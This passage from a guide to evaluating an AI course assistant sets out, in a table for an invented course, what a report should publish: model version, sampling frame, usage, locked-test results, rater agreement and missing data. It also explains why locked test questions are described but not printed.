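### What to publish

Readers can't judge a figure like 86.5 percent without knowing which answers it describes and who rated them. A report on our course would contain at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the invented course |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Full name and version of the model, the prompt, the dates of the semester and of every change |
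| Sampling frame | All queries from consenting students in weeks 1 to 14, without staff tests and empty conversations |
| Users and queries | 190 of 300 students sent 3,000 queries, and the ten busiest sent 700 |
| Test | 86 of 100 locked questions answered well, with the source of the questions and the number of times staff used the set |
| Live ratings | Queries, ratings and good answers in each group, and the weighted estimate of 86.5 percent (82 to 91) |
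| Rubric | The question put to raters and the course's rule on solutions, each with examples |
| Agreement | Of 60 shared answers, both raters accepted 48 and rejected 6, and each rejected 3 that the other accepted |
| Student replies | 204 of 240 said yes |
| Missing data | 360 requests for feedback without a reply, and 20 further users who withheld consent |

Barghorn and colleagues report much of this for EPFL, including that students asked between 1 and 43 questions each. By their figures, the survey results cover about two thirds of the forum's users and only a sixth of the 610 enrolled students.

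The report should describe the locked questions but not print them, because the next person to tune the prompt could read them. Commey also warns that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models.
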